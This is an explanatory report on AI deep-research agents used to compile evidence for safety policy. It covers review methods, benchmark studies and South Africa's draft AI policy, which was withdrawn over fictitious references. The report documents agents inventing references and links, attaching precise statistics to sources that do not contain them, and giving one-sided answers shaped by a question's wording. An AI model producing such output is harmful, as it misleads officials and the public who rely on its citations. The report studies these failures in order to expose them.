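# Risks of using AI research agents to compile the evidence for safety policy

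## How evidence is gathered for policy and what research agents do

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans searches, reads the sources it finds and writes a cited report with little human direction. Vendors often call the product "deep research". The report resembles an evidence synthesis, in which researchers find, judge and combine the existing studies on a question to reach an overall conclusion. Safety policy, which aims to prevent harm, depends on such syntheses. Regulators consult them before they license a drug, and governments now want them for the risks of AI.

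Civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents, as Leam reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026). Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four ways of using a model on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, although the choice shapes the evidence a government acts on. The British innovation charity Nesta has built a dedicated tool, Policy Atlas, to find and synthesise policy evidence. According to Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care have taken part in its pilots. Much of the attraction is speed. A conventional review takes over a year on average from registration to publication, as Xue, Zhou and colleagues note in *ReviewPilot* (2026), and an agent usually delivers in under half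 an hour.

### The steps of a systematic review

A systematic review synthesises evidence using a protocol fixed in advance, a documented search and stated rules for including studies. The best-known rules for conducting one come from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research. Its reviews are also the usual benchmark in tests of AI. Cochrane numbers its conduct standards from C1 to C75 in the order the work is done, and the first 23 cover planning before the search.

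Reviewers begin with a question narrow enough to answer. If the question is whether an intervention works, they usually specify the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes. For example, "Do masks work?" might become "Among hospital staff, do respirators prevent more influenza infections than surgical masks?"

Next the team writes the protocol, which sets out how it will search, which studies it will include and how it will analyse them. *Starting a review*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), explains that reviewers who already know the evidence may let that knowledge influence which studies they include and which comparisons they make. Writing the protocol first reduces the opportunity for this.

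Cochrane wants reviewers to search as widely as possible. Searches for its own reviews must include the trial register CENTRAL and, where reviewers have access, the medical databases MEDLINE and Embase. Studies with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, so reviewers may also search grey literature, meaning reports, preprints and other documents published outside peer-reviewed journals.

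In the screening step that follows, two people independently compare titles and abstracts with the inclusion rules, then read the full texts of the papers that pass and record their reasons for any exclusions. The duplication guards against the errors one person makes working alone. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study at an estimated 13% when a single reviewer screens the abstracts.

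The reviewers then use the same form for each included study to record who took part, what the researchers did, and what they measured and found. They judge each study's quality with a standard tool, checking, for example, how the researchers assigned participants to groups and whether participants knew which group they were in. They combine results only after these steps. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers use meta-analysis to compute an average effect, giving more weight to more precise studies. Otherwise, they compare the findings in a structured narrative.

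Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for their conclusion, meaning how far readers can trust the studies, taken together, to show the true effect. Most health reviewers use a scheme called GRADE, whose ratings run from high to very low. A review can therefore report a large effect but low certainty that the effect is real.

Many published reviews fall short of this description. In a random sample of 300 reviews indexed in November 2020, cited by Cochrane, fewer than half gave information about a protocol or registration, and at least a fifth did not state which years the search covered. A fair comparison between AI research agents and published reviews has to account for these shortcomings.

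### What a rapid evidence review leaves out

A rapid evidence review is a shortened synthesis, done in days or weeks when a policy decision cannot wait a year. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance*, allow up to six months for Cochrane's own rapid reviews. They also let a team narrow the question to a few outcomes, search as few as two databases and limit the search for grey literature. Two people screen at least 20% of the records, and if they agree closely, one person may screen the rest. The guidance group acknowledges that the 20% comes from its own experience, not from a study. One person extracts the data and rates each study's risk of bias, and a second checks the work. The team may restrict certainty ratings to the critical outcomes.

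Garritty and colleagues still want a rapid review to have a protocol, and they discourage teams from dropping the assessment of bias altogether. They also expect teams to describe every shortcut and how it might have affected the findings, so that readers of a good rapid review can see what is missing from it.

### How a research agent works

Research agents differ in detail, but their makers describe much the same cycle. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, lists the steps in order as plan, search, read, iterate and output.

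The model first breaks the request into smaller tasks. In ChatGPT, the user can edit this plan before the research begins and limit the search to chosen websites, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The agent then writes search queries, selects results, opens some of them, and condenses what it reads. Some designs use several agents. In Anthropic's system, according to a company description quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, a lead agent plans the work, and subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The agent looks for gaps in what it has found and "searches again", as Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* puts it. Finally, the model writes the report and cites sources for its statements.

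Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, set the cycle out formally. The agent has three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns the top *k* results for a query, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. The pages gathered in this way form an evidence pool *D*, and the report is

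*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*),

where *q* is the user's question and θ stands for the trained parameters of the language model. The notation makes two weaknesses easy to see. A study that never reaches the top *k* for any query will usually stay out of *D*, unless some other page links to it. And because the report depends on θ as well as on *D*, a sentence in it can come from patterns the model absorbed in training, with no page behind it.

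Vendors publish figures on how much their agents read. Google estimates that a typical task uses about 80 search queries and 250,000 tokens of input, costs $1 to $3 and in most cases finishes within 20 minutes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 250,000 tokens is about the length of 25 journal articles, though search results and repeated context take up part of that. A larger version uses up to about 160 queries and 900,000 tokens. For comparison, Xue and colleagues took their test material from expert reviews of four diseases, which supplied 5,614 titles and abstracts. The experts had kept 854 of them.

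Reviewers stop searching when they have worked through the sources in their protocol, whereas an agent stops when the model determines that it has enough information. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a trade-off at each step between comprehensiveness, computing cost and the user's waiting time.

| Review step | Nearest counterpart in the agent's loop | What happens to the step |
|---|---|---|
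| Question | The user's prompt, sometimes with clarifying questions | Kept, in a looser form |
| Protocol | A research plan, which the user can edit in some products | Compressed: a list of tasks, usually without inclusion rules |
| Search | Dozens of queries, mostly to a web search engine | Compressed: top-ranked results only |
| Screening | The choice of which links to open | Compressed: one pass, no list of exclusions |
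| Data extraction | Summaries of the pages | Compressed: no common form for all studies |
| Study quality | General filtering of sources | Skipped as a separate step |
| Combining results | Prose synthesis | Compressed: usually no meta-analysis |
| Conclusion with certainty | The wording of the report | Conclusion kept, formal rating skipped |

The study-quality row needs a qualification, since vendors do describe their agents as evaluating sources. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides agents' work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. It covers trustworthiness under web exploration, where it means filtering out noisy or conflicting pages. This is different from checking whether a particular trial assigned its participants at random.

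The screening row matters most to anyone who wants to check the result. Xue and colleagues point out that deep research tools do not show which papers they excluded or why. ChatGPT gives the user an activity history and a list of sources used, but neither is a record of rejected studies. Engineers can build agents that keep such a record. Cruz (2026), in *PARIS*, presents a system that logs each query word for word and gives a reason for each screening decision, which is more than many human teams report. But PARIS has no module for appraising studies, so Cruz classes its output as closer to a scoping review, a map of what research exists, than to a full systematic review.

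### Agents, chatbots and screening tools

Published evaluations test several kinds of AI system, and a result for one kind says little about another.

A chatbot without search answers from its trained parameters alone, so any reference it gives is a reconstruction from training. Many chatbots can now search, but Wong, Ong and colleagues, in *Deep Research Agents* (2026), distinguish their single round of retrieval from an agent's repeated rounds, in which each set of findings shapes the next query. They regard agents as an incremental advance on existing retrieval techniques, with the novelty in the layer that coordinates planning and tools. They also say that agents inherit the limits of those techniques, including dependence on open-access material and opaque ranking of sources. In *Research with ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's search feature does not replace specialised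 databases such as subscription research tools.

A specialised screening tool does much less than an agent. Human reviewers run the search and load the results, and the software ranks or classifies each record by its likely relevance. ASReview, for instance, learns from the reviewer's decisions and moves promising records to the front of the queue. Broader review software such as EPPI-Reviewer, DistillerSR and Covidence supports several stages of a review, and *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* cites a catalogue of 225 software tools. These programs leave the protocol, the search and the conclusion to people. An agent carries out nearly the whole review, so it can introduce mistakes at nearly any stage.

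### Recall, precision and F1

Most of the evaluations report their results as three numbers. Suppose 20 relevant studies exist on a question, and an agent cites 10 studies, 8 of which are relevant.

Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system found: 8 of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of the reported items that are relevant or correct: 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

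F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

The ordinary average would be 60%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a system cannot get a high F1 score by doing well on only precision or only recall.

Real results can look like the example. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports 88% precision and 40% recall for a class of language-processing tools that answer clinical questions, which suits filtering but not a comprehensive search. In the test described in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, human reviewers found eight relevant reviews in the PubMed database. Every mode of GPT-5, including deep research, found two of the eight, a recall of 25%, though on a very small list.

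For policy, low recall is harder to notice than low precision. A careful reader can estimate precision by opening the citations, but can't tell from the page that the agent missed 12 studies. Someone would need to know independently which studies exist to count the missing ones.

Recall can also measure different things. For a screening tool, it covers only the records that humans have already loaded, so a study their search missed does not lower the score. For an agent, it usually covers the search as well. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 87.8% to 95.8% for AI-assisted screening, which is not directly comparable to an agent's 25%.

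Average scores can also mislead. Xue and colleagues report a best screening score of 0.776 in macro F1, which is the mean of the F1 for records to include and the F1 for records to exclude. In their test set, a program that rejected every record would miss every relevant study, yet it would classify 85% of records correctly and score about 0.46 in macro F1.

### Where the failures arise

Four failures recur in evaluations of research agents. Two are bad citations, which arise at the end of the loop, when the model writes and attaches sources. A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, and an unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not back the claim. The third is biased search, which arises earlier, when the agent words its queries and picks from the ranked results. The fourth is that the agent may then rely too heavily on the sources it saw first or most prominently,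 as Yu and colleagues observe.

Thin coverage results from how agents select sources, read them and decide when to stop. Yu and colleagues describe agents that work from search snippets without opening the page, and others that finish before gathering the evidence the task requires. Overconfident conclusions arise when the model summarises and writes, because no earlier step has rated how strong the studies are, and the model is not required to word its conclusions accordingly.

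An error at one step can also cause errors at later steps. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced agents through 100 tasks chosen because they tend to provoke errors, and looked for planned actions based on something false the agent had produced earlier. In the five systems where they could measure this, such actions made up between 0.2% and 1.8% of the total. That share is small, but it doesn't measure the consequences of those actions, and one false premise early in a run can misdirect many later searches.

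## Citations that are invented or do not support the claim

A citation lets the reader of an agent's report check a claim without repeating the search, but it can fail in four ways. Suppose a report for a health ministry cites a trial for the claim that respirators cut influenza among nurses by a quarter. The trial may not exist. The trial may be real, but the report may give the wrong authors, title or journal. The link may lead to a page that has gone offline. Or the citation may be accurate and the link may work, but the trial found no such reduction.

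A program can find a dead link in seconds, and a search of a bibliographic database will usually expose an invented title. Citations that do not support the claim are the most common of these faults in published tests, and they take longer to catch because someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

### How the faults arise

A language model writes references as it writes any other text, by producing one likely fragment after another. Because references follow a regular pattern, the model can write a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist. Wong and colleagues describe a test by Ong and colleagues, who asked three research agents to review the literature on oculomics, the study of how the eye shows signs of disease elsewhere in the body. Some of the agents' citations attributed nonexistent articles to real researchers.

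The same process produces wrong details when the model has a real work only roughly right. In another test that Wong and colleagues summarise, Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a review of dermatology literature. They could identify about 95% of the works that OpenAI's Deep Research cited, but only about 70% of its references were completely correct, so roughly a quarter referred to a real work but contained errors. A patient reader can usually still find such a work, but the errors make fabrication harder to detect automatically because a program has to tell a garbled title from an invented one.

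Most dead links point to pages that once existed but have since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. A slightly outdated search index will still return such pages to an agent.

A citation can fail to support its claim for several reasons. The model may merge the findings of two studies, drop a qualification, or put the citation after the wrong sentence. It may also write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page on the same topic.

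Search reduces invention because it gives the model real titles and addresses to copy. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 40% to 70% of the medical links from models without search were valid. In their own main comparison, which covered systems with search, 81% to 95% of links opened. But a model writes addresses as ordinary text unless engineers restrict it to pages it has visited, so it can give an address it never opened. Rao and colleagues found a sign of this in four OpenAI models with search. None of the models' failed links appeared in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages. If the models had copied their links from a search index, some of the failures should have been old pages that had since gone offline. The team also suspects that agents blend the addresses of several pages into a plausible new one, but outsiders cannot confirm this without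 access to the products' internals.

### How many of the links exist

Rao and colleagues used the same archive to sort failed links. They called a link non-resolving if it returned an error or did not connect. If the archive held a copy of the page from any date, the link was stale. If it held none, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed. Hence

non-resolving links = stale links + hallucinated links.

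They applied this to two sets of questions. For DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, they analysed existing answers from two research agents and eight models with ordinary search. For ExpertQA, a set of questions from experts in 32 fields, they collected new answers from three models with search. The abstract gives a total of about 221,000 links, including 53,090 from DeepResearch Bench. However, the ten DeepResearch Bench systems in the results account for only 23,269 links, so the published rates are based on a total of about 191,000.

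On DeepResearch Bench, 3.0% to 13.3% of links had probably never existed, depending on the system, and 5.4% to 18.5% did not resolve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both counts. It supplied 113 links per task on average, so its average report contained about 15 links that had probably never existed and another six that had gone offline.

Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This is weak evidence that agents in general are worse, because almost three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models, and most of its failed links were to real pages that had gone offline. Google's products allow a cleaner comparison because they share a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search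 and 13.3% as an agent. Something in that agent's longer process made invention more likely, but OpenAI's result suggests that a different design can avoid this.

In the ExpertQA answers, 8.2% of links did not resolve, and the rate varied by subject from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Differences within a single model were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where GPT-5.1's was 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5.3%. These figures include stale links, and none of the three systems was a research agent.

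Rao and colleagues regard their rates of invention as lower bounds, partly because they did not count links to sites that block automated visitors. Their method can also overstate the rates, because it counts a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never copied it.

The team then tested a repair by giving three models a short program called urlhealth, which tries each link and looks up the failures in the archive, and letting them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of links in the final answers still did not resolve, because it kept generating links that the program had already flagged.

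The program could not check between 10% and 20% of links because of timeouts, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. The repair also addresses only whether a link exists, so a model can pass the test by replacing an invented link with a live page that does not support the claim.

### Invented references in published papers

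An agent can also pick up an invented reference from a real paper. If it copies an entry from the paper's reference list, it repeats any mistake the human authors left in it.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then tried Google Scholar for those still missing. Some real works also fail this lookup because the indexes lack them or the software misreads the title. The team therefore measured the failure rate from before language models were widely used, and attributed only the increase above that rate to invented references.

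By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. SSRN hosts working papers in social science and law, so it is a likely source for policy reports. Projecting these trends to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many genuine ones, so a reader cannot avoid the problem by discarding papers that look suspicious. Existing checks remove few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true number of invented references may be higher, because their lookup accepts any title that Google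 Scholar shows several papers citing, including an invented one that enough authors have copied.

A second audit, published in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, checked papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in every 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a fabricated reference. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the total as 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, over a little more than three years. That is far fewer than the 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

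The counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the team may have excluded most invented references before the check began. The team also measured how many of its flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes it had missed. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if authors now cite more real works that the indexes lack.

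Both teams found the sharpest rise from mid-2024. The *Lancet* audit could not determine the cause, and it lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence about the cause, since invented references were more common in papers whose abstracts showed linguistic signs of AI writing. According to Retraction Watch, *Nature* has also reported that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

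Invented references also appear in AI research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They found at least one invented reference in nearly 300 papers, half of them from EMNLP 2025. Government reports have contained invented references as well.

### Whether the source backs the claim

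*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses eight measures that software can compute, based on 16 common failures identified in an earlier study of experts using AI search tools. In August 2025, the team put 303 questions to public products. The questions were 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contested issues, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

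A language model first splits each answer into statements and marks the ones relevant to the question. The method then builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid *F*, it is 1 if the source backs the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. GPT-5 makes that judgement. Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves only the citations that hold up:

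citation accuracy = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*C*

citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*F*

In the paper's worked example, an answer makes seven citations, and the source supports the statement in four of them. Accuracy, which works like precision, is therefore 4/7, or 57%. Among all possible pairs of a statement and a source, there are ten in which the source supports the statement, and the answer cites four of these. Thoroughness, which works like recall, is therefore 4/10, or 40%.

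The same grids give the share of relevant statements that no listed source backs, the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, and the share of sources that are necessary. A source is necessary if it belongs to the smallest set that covers every supported statement. The other three measures concern the answer's text. The first is the share of statements that are relevant. The other two apply to debate questions. An answer is one-sided if it lacks statements for at least one side, and overconfident if it is one-sided and its wording gets the highest confidence score.

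| Measure (%) | GPT-5 Deep Research | YouChat | Copilot Think Deeper | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 27.1 |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 53.6 |
| Sources never cited | 0.0 | 66.3 | 32.6 | 57.5 | 14.5 |
| Necessary sources | 87.5 | 63.2 | 31.2 | 5.5 | 33.1 |
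| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 22.5 | 12.4 |
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 63.1 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

The abstract reports that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%. The lower figure seems to be Gemini's, which is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the results table.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. An average Perplexity answer had about 30 statements, of which seven were relevant, and about six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, the sources supported three or four statements. But 97.5% of relevant statements were unsupported, which leaves fewer than one supported relevant statement per answer. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. GPT-5's judgements of support are also open to doubt. When two people repeated 100 of them,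 the correlation was 0.62, which the team calls moderate agreement. In a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they do not treat the model's judgements as ground truth. The ranking of the products is therefore less certain than the broad finding that every agent gave many citations that did not support its statements.

Many of the debate questions lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to both the favourable and the unfavourable wording of the same debate, so the wording determined the conclusion. A person might also answer a leading question as put, but an official who asks an agent why a proposed rule will fail is likely to receive a well-referenced case against the rule. The agents at least wrote more cautiously than some AI search engines, such as Perplexity's ordinary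 search mode, which used very confident language in over 90% of its debate answers.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) connected 14 newer models to web search and gave them 130 research questions. A program extracted each citation with its sentence, fetched the page, and tested three things that people tend to conflate in a casual check: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two.

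For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The cited pages supported the claims much less often, from 38.9% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, but its cited pages supported the claims just 47.7% of the time. A civil servant who spot-checks such a report by clicking on links will usually reach a live, relevant page, and may trust the report more than they should.

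The team also varied how much two of the models could search, by capping the number of tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations supported | Claude Opus 4.6: citations supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

When the models searched more, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload: a model with more passages to combine more often mixes up which source contained which fact. The design is stronger than a comparison between products, because the model stays the same and only the amount of searching changes. However, it covers only two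 models, and the tables give no sample sizes or margins of error. Another possible explanation is that a model that has read more writes more specific sentences, with more figures that a judge can fail to find. Either way, an official who asks for a more exhaustive search cannot assume that the citations will be as good.

The absolute scores depend on strict rules. The judge scored uncertain cases as failures. A citation at the end of a passage counted as covering every uncited sentence before it, even though it may have applied only to the last one. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about two printed pages of text. The paper states no limit for the support check, but if a similar one applied, the check would have missed evidence deep inside a long government report.

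### How errors pass from one agent to another

In a research agent made up of several agents, one may condense web pages, another may write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator may turn the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. The orchestrator can repeat its notes faithfully and still report a figure that another agent made up two steps earlier.

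To find where errors enter, the researchers checked each sentence against the input received by the agent that wrote it. They distinguished four mistakes: an agent may write a sentence that its input does not support (a hallucination), rely on input that had no citation, leave the citation off its own sentence, or cite only some of the sources that the sentence needs. The method traces a faulty sentence in the final report back through the agents to the one that introduced the fault.

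Hirsch and colleagues applied this to 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks and the three open-source systems that ranked highest on that benchmark in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. Agents that summarised one document at a time did best. In MS-Agent, under 1% of their sentences contained a mistake. In AI-Q, mistakes appeared in 62.0% of sentences from the agent that summarised all the pages for a query together, and in 70.8% of sentences from the agent that wrote notes from those summaries. Combining documents, which evidence synthesis depends on, seems to be the difficult step.

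Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, even though it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the note-writing agent. The orchestrator writes the final text, and many faulty notes never reach that text.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations for statements that the orchestrator's material did support. Some MS-Agent reports cited the internal number of a note instead of a source. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout, did worst. Hallucinations made up 95% of its errors, and it repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them. An invented statistic with a citation is much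 more dangerous for a policy reader than a missing reference, because the sentence looks better sourced than those around it. The team suspects that the model's capability matters more than how the agents are arranged, but has not tested this by running one system with different models.

They also tried two small changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator raw extracts from the sources instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On this larger set of 50 tasks, each change raised the share of supported sentences by about five points from 64.5%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the improvement could be partly due to chance.

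### Claims that nobody could confirm

A sentence can be true even if the page it cites does not support it. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked whether claims were correct, regardless of their citations. It covered 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial products. An agent built on GPT-5 mini extracted the verifiable statements, searched the web for evidence on them, and labelled each one right, wrong or unknown.

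The share of statements that were right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Gemini each scored about 76%, Qwen and Doubao about 70%, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 just over 60%. Every product had 1.8 to 3.9 times as many unknown statements as wrong ones. An average Gemini report had 87 checkable statements, of which 67 were right, four were wrong and 16 were unknown.

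An unknown statement takes an official more time to deal with than a wrong one, which the official can delete. Some unknown statements will be true, with the evidence behind a paywall or in a document that the checking agent did not find within its limit of 30 steps. Others will be inventions that nobody has contradicted because nobody else has written about them. To tell the two apart, the official has to redo part of the research.

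The split between "wrong" and "unknown" is also the least tested part of the result. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and their labels matched the agent's 73% of the time. But the team merged "wrong" and "unknown" into one category for this comparison, so the experts never checked the boundary between them. An expert then reviewed 20 disagreements and found the agent correct in 70% of them, but the expert had help from GPT-5.2, so this check was not fully independent.

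These reports also cast some doubt on *DeepTRACE*. Both teams collected Gemini reports in August 2025. Wang and colleagues found 87 checkable statements per report, while *DeepTRACE* found 24 statements of any kind. The teams asked different questions, but the *DeepTRACE* scripts may also have captured only part of the longer reports.

### Why the rates differ so much

Google's Gemini Deep Research appears in four of these tests, with error rates between 5% and about 50%.

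| Test | What the researchers counted as an error | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | A link that probably never existed | 13.3% of links |
| Keplinger and colleagues, in Wong and colleagues | A reference with invented authors or title | About half of references |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | A citation whose source does not back the statement | 49.7% of citations |
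| Wang and colleagues | A claim that other evidence contradicts | 4.8% of checkable claims |

All four figures could be right, because they measure different errors. A reference can have a false title but a working link, and a cited page can fail to support a claim that is true. Anyone who quotes a "hallucination rate" for research agents needs to say which kind of error it measures.

Researchers also differ in which cases they leave out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the pages and excluded them from the support figures, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted uncertain cases as failures. Rao and colleagues point out that most tests of support assume the source exists, and that the scores are too high if some links are invented.

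The rate of citation errors also depends on the task. A dermatology review needs formal references to journal articles, many of them behind paywalls, and a formal reference has more details for a model to get wrong than a web address does. Tasks in finance or technology can often rely on open web pages. None of these tests used questions that a government had asked an agent while preparing a rule, so the rate for policy work could be higher or lower than the published rates.

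All four studies of support and accuracy used language models as judges. Hirsch and colleagues' judge matched people's labels exactly in 76% of cases, and Wang and colleagues' did so in 73%. Since roughly a quarter of judgements in these two studies differed from people's labels, a gap of a few points between two products means little. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 judgements by hand, but do not report how often it agreed with people. Automated claim checkers, which some propose as a safeguard, have the same problem.

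The systems tested are also old. Ong and colleagues tested an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rao and colleagues analysed DeepResearch Bench answers from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. *DeepTRACE* and *DeepResearchEval* used reports from the second half of 2025. Onweller and colleagues tested the most recent models in these studies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had superseded all of their commercial models named here.

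The one study that compares successive model versions gives little reason to assume that newer models will do better, though they may well. Onweller and colleagues found that support rose from 51.8% to 58.7% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but fell from 58.8% to 47.7% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 54.2% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In all six models, at least 97% of the links worked.

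## False references in official documents

The tests in the previous section used questions researchers chose. Governments have provided another kind of evidence by publishing documents that cite nonexistent works. In the best-documented cases, someone outside the government noticed the error, so it is possible to trace how long it went uncorrected, what consequences it had and whether the policy depended on it.

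### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI and invited comments until 10 June. Cabinet had approved the text on 25 March and 1 April, as Nozulela (2026) reports in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability was unclear. It also called for "vigilant human oversight", according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

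On 25 April, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. The department acknowledged discrepancies but at first maintained that they did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on X that an internal inquiry had confirmed the report and that he was withdrawing the draft. He wrote that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (Daily Investor, *Minister withdraws AI policy that used fake sources*).

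The draft had been public for 16 days, but its legal withdrawal took longer. ITWeb (2026) reports that the minister's notice appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to close. Nobody expects a cabinet to check footnotes, so the department that wrote the draft was the only real safeguard before publication, and it missed the false references.

The department suspended two officials while it investigated. It planned to send a revised draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, nine months after the policy first reached that stage in April 2026. The false references caused only part of the delay. DLA Piper notes that the policy was originally due to be adopted in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft came out.

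It is harder to say whether the policy depended on the invented works. Its drafters drew on the European Union's AI Act, UNESCO's principles and the OECD's recommendation on AI, all of which exist, and a government can propose an ombudsperson without citing a journal article. To that extent, the department's first response was defensible. But the six invented entries suggest that nobody tried to open those sources, and readers have little reason to assume that anyone read the other 61.

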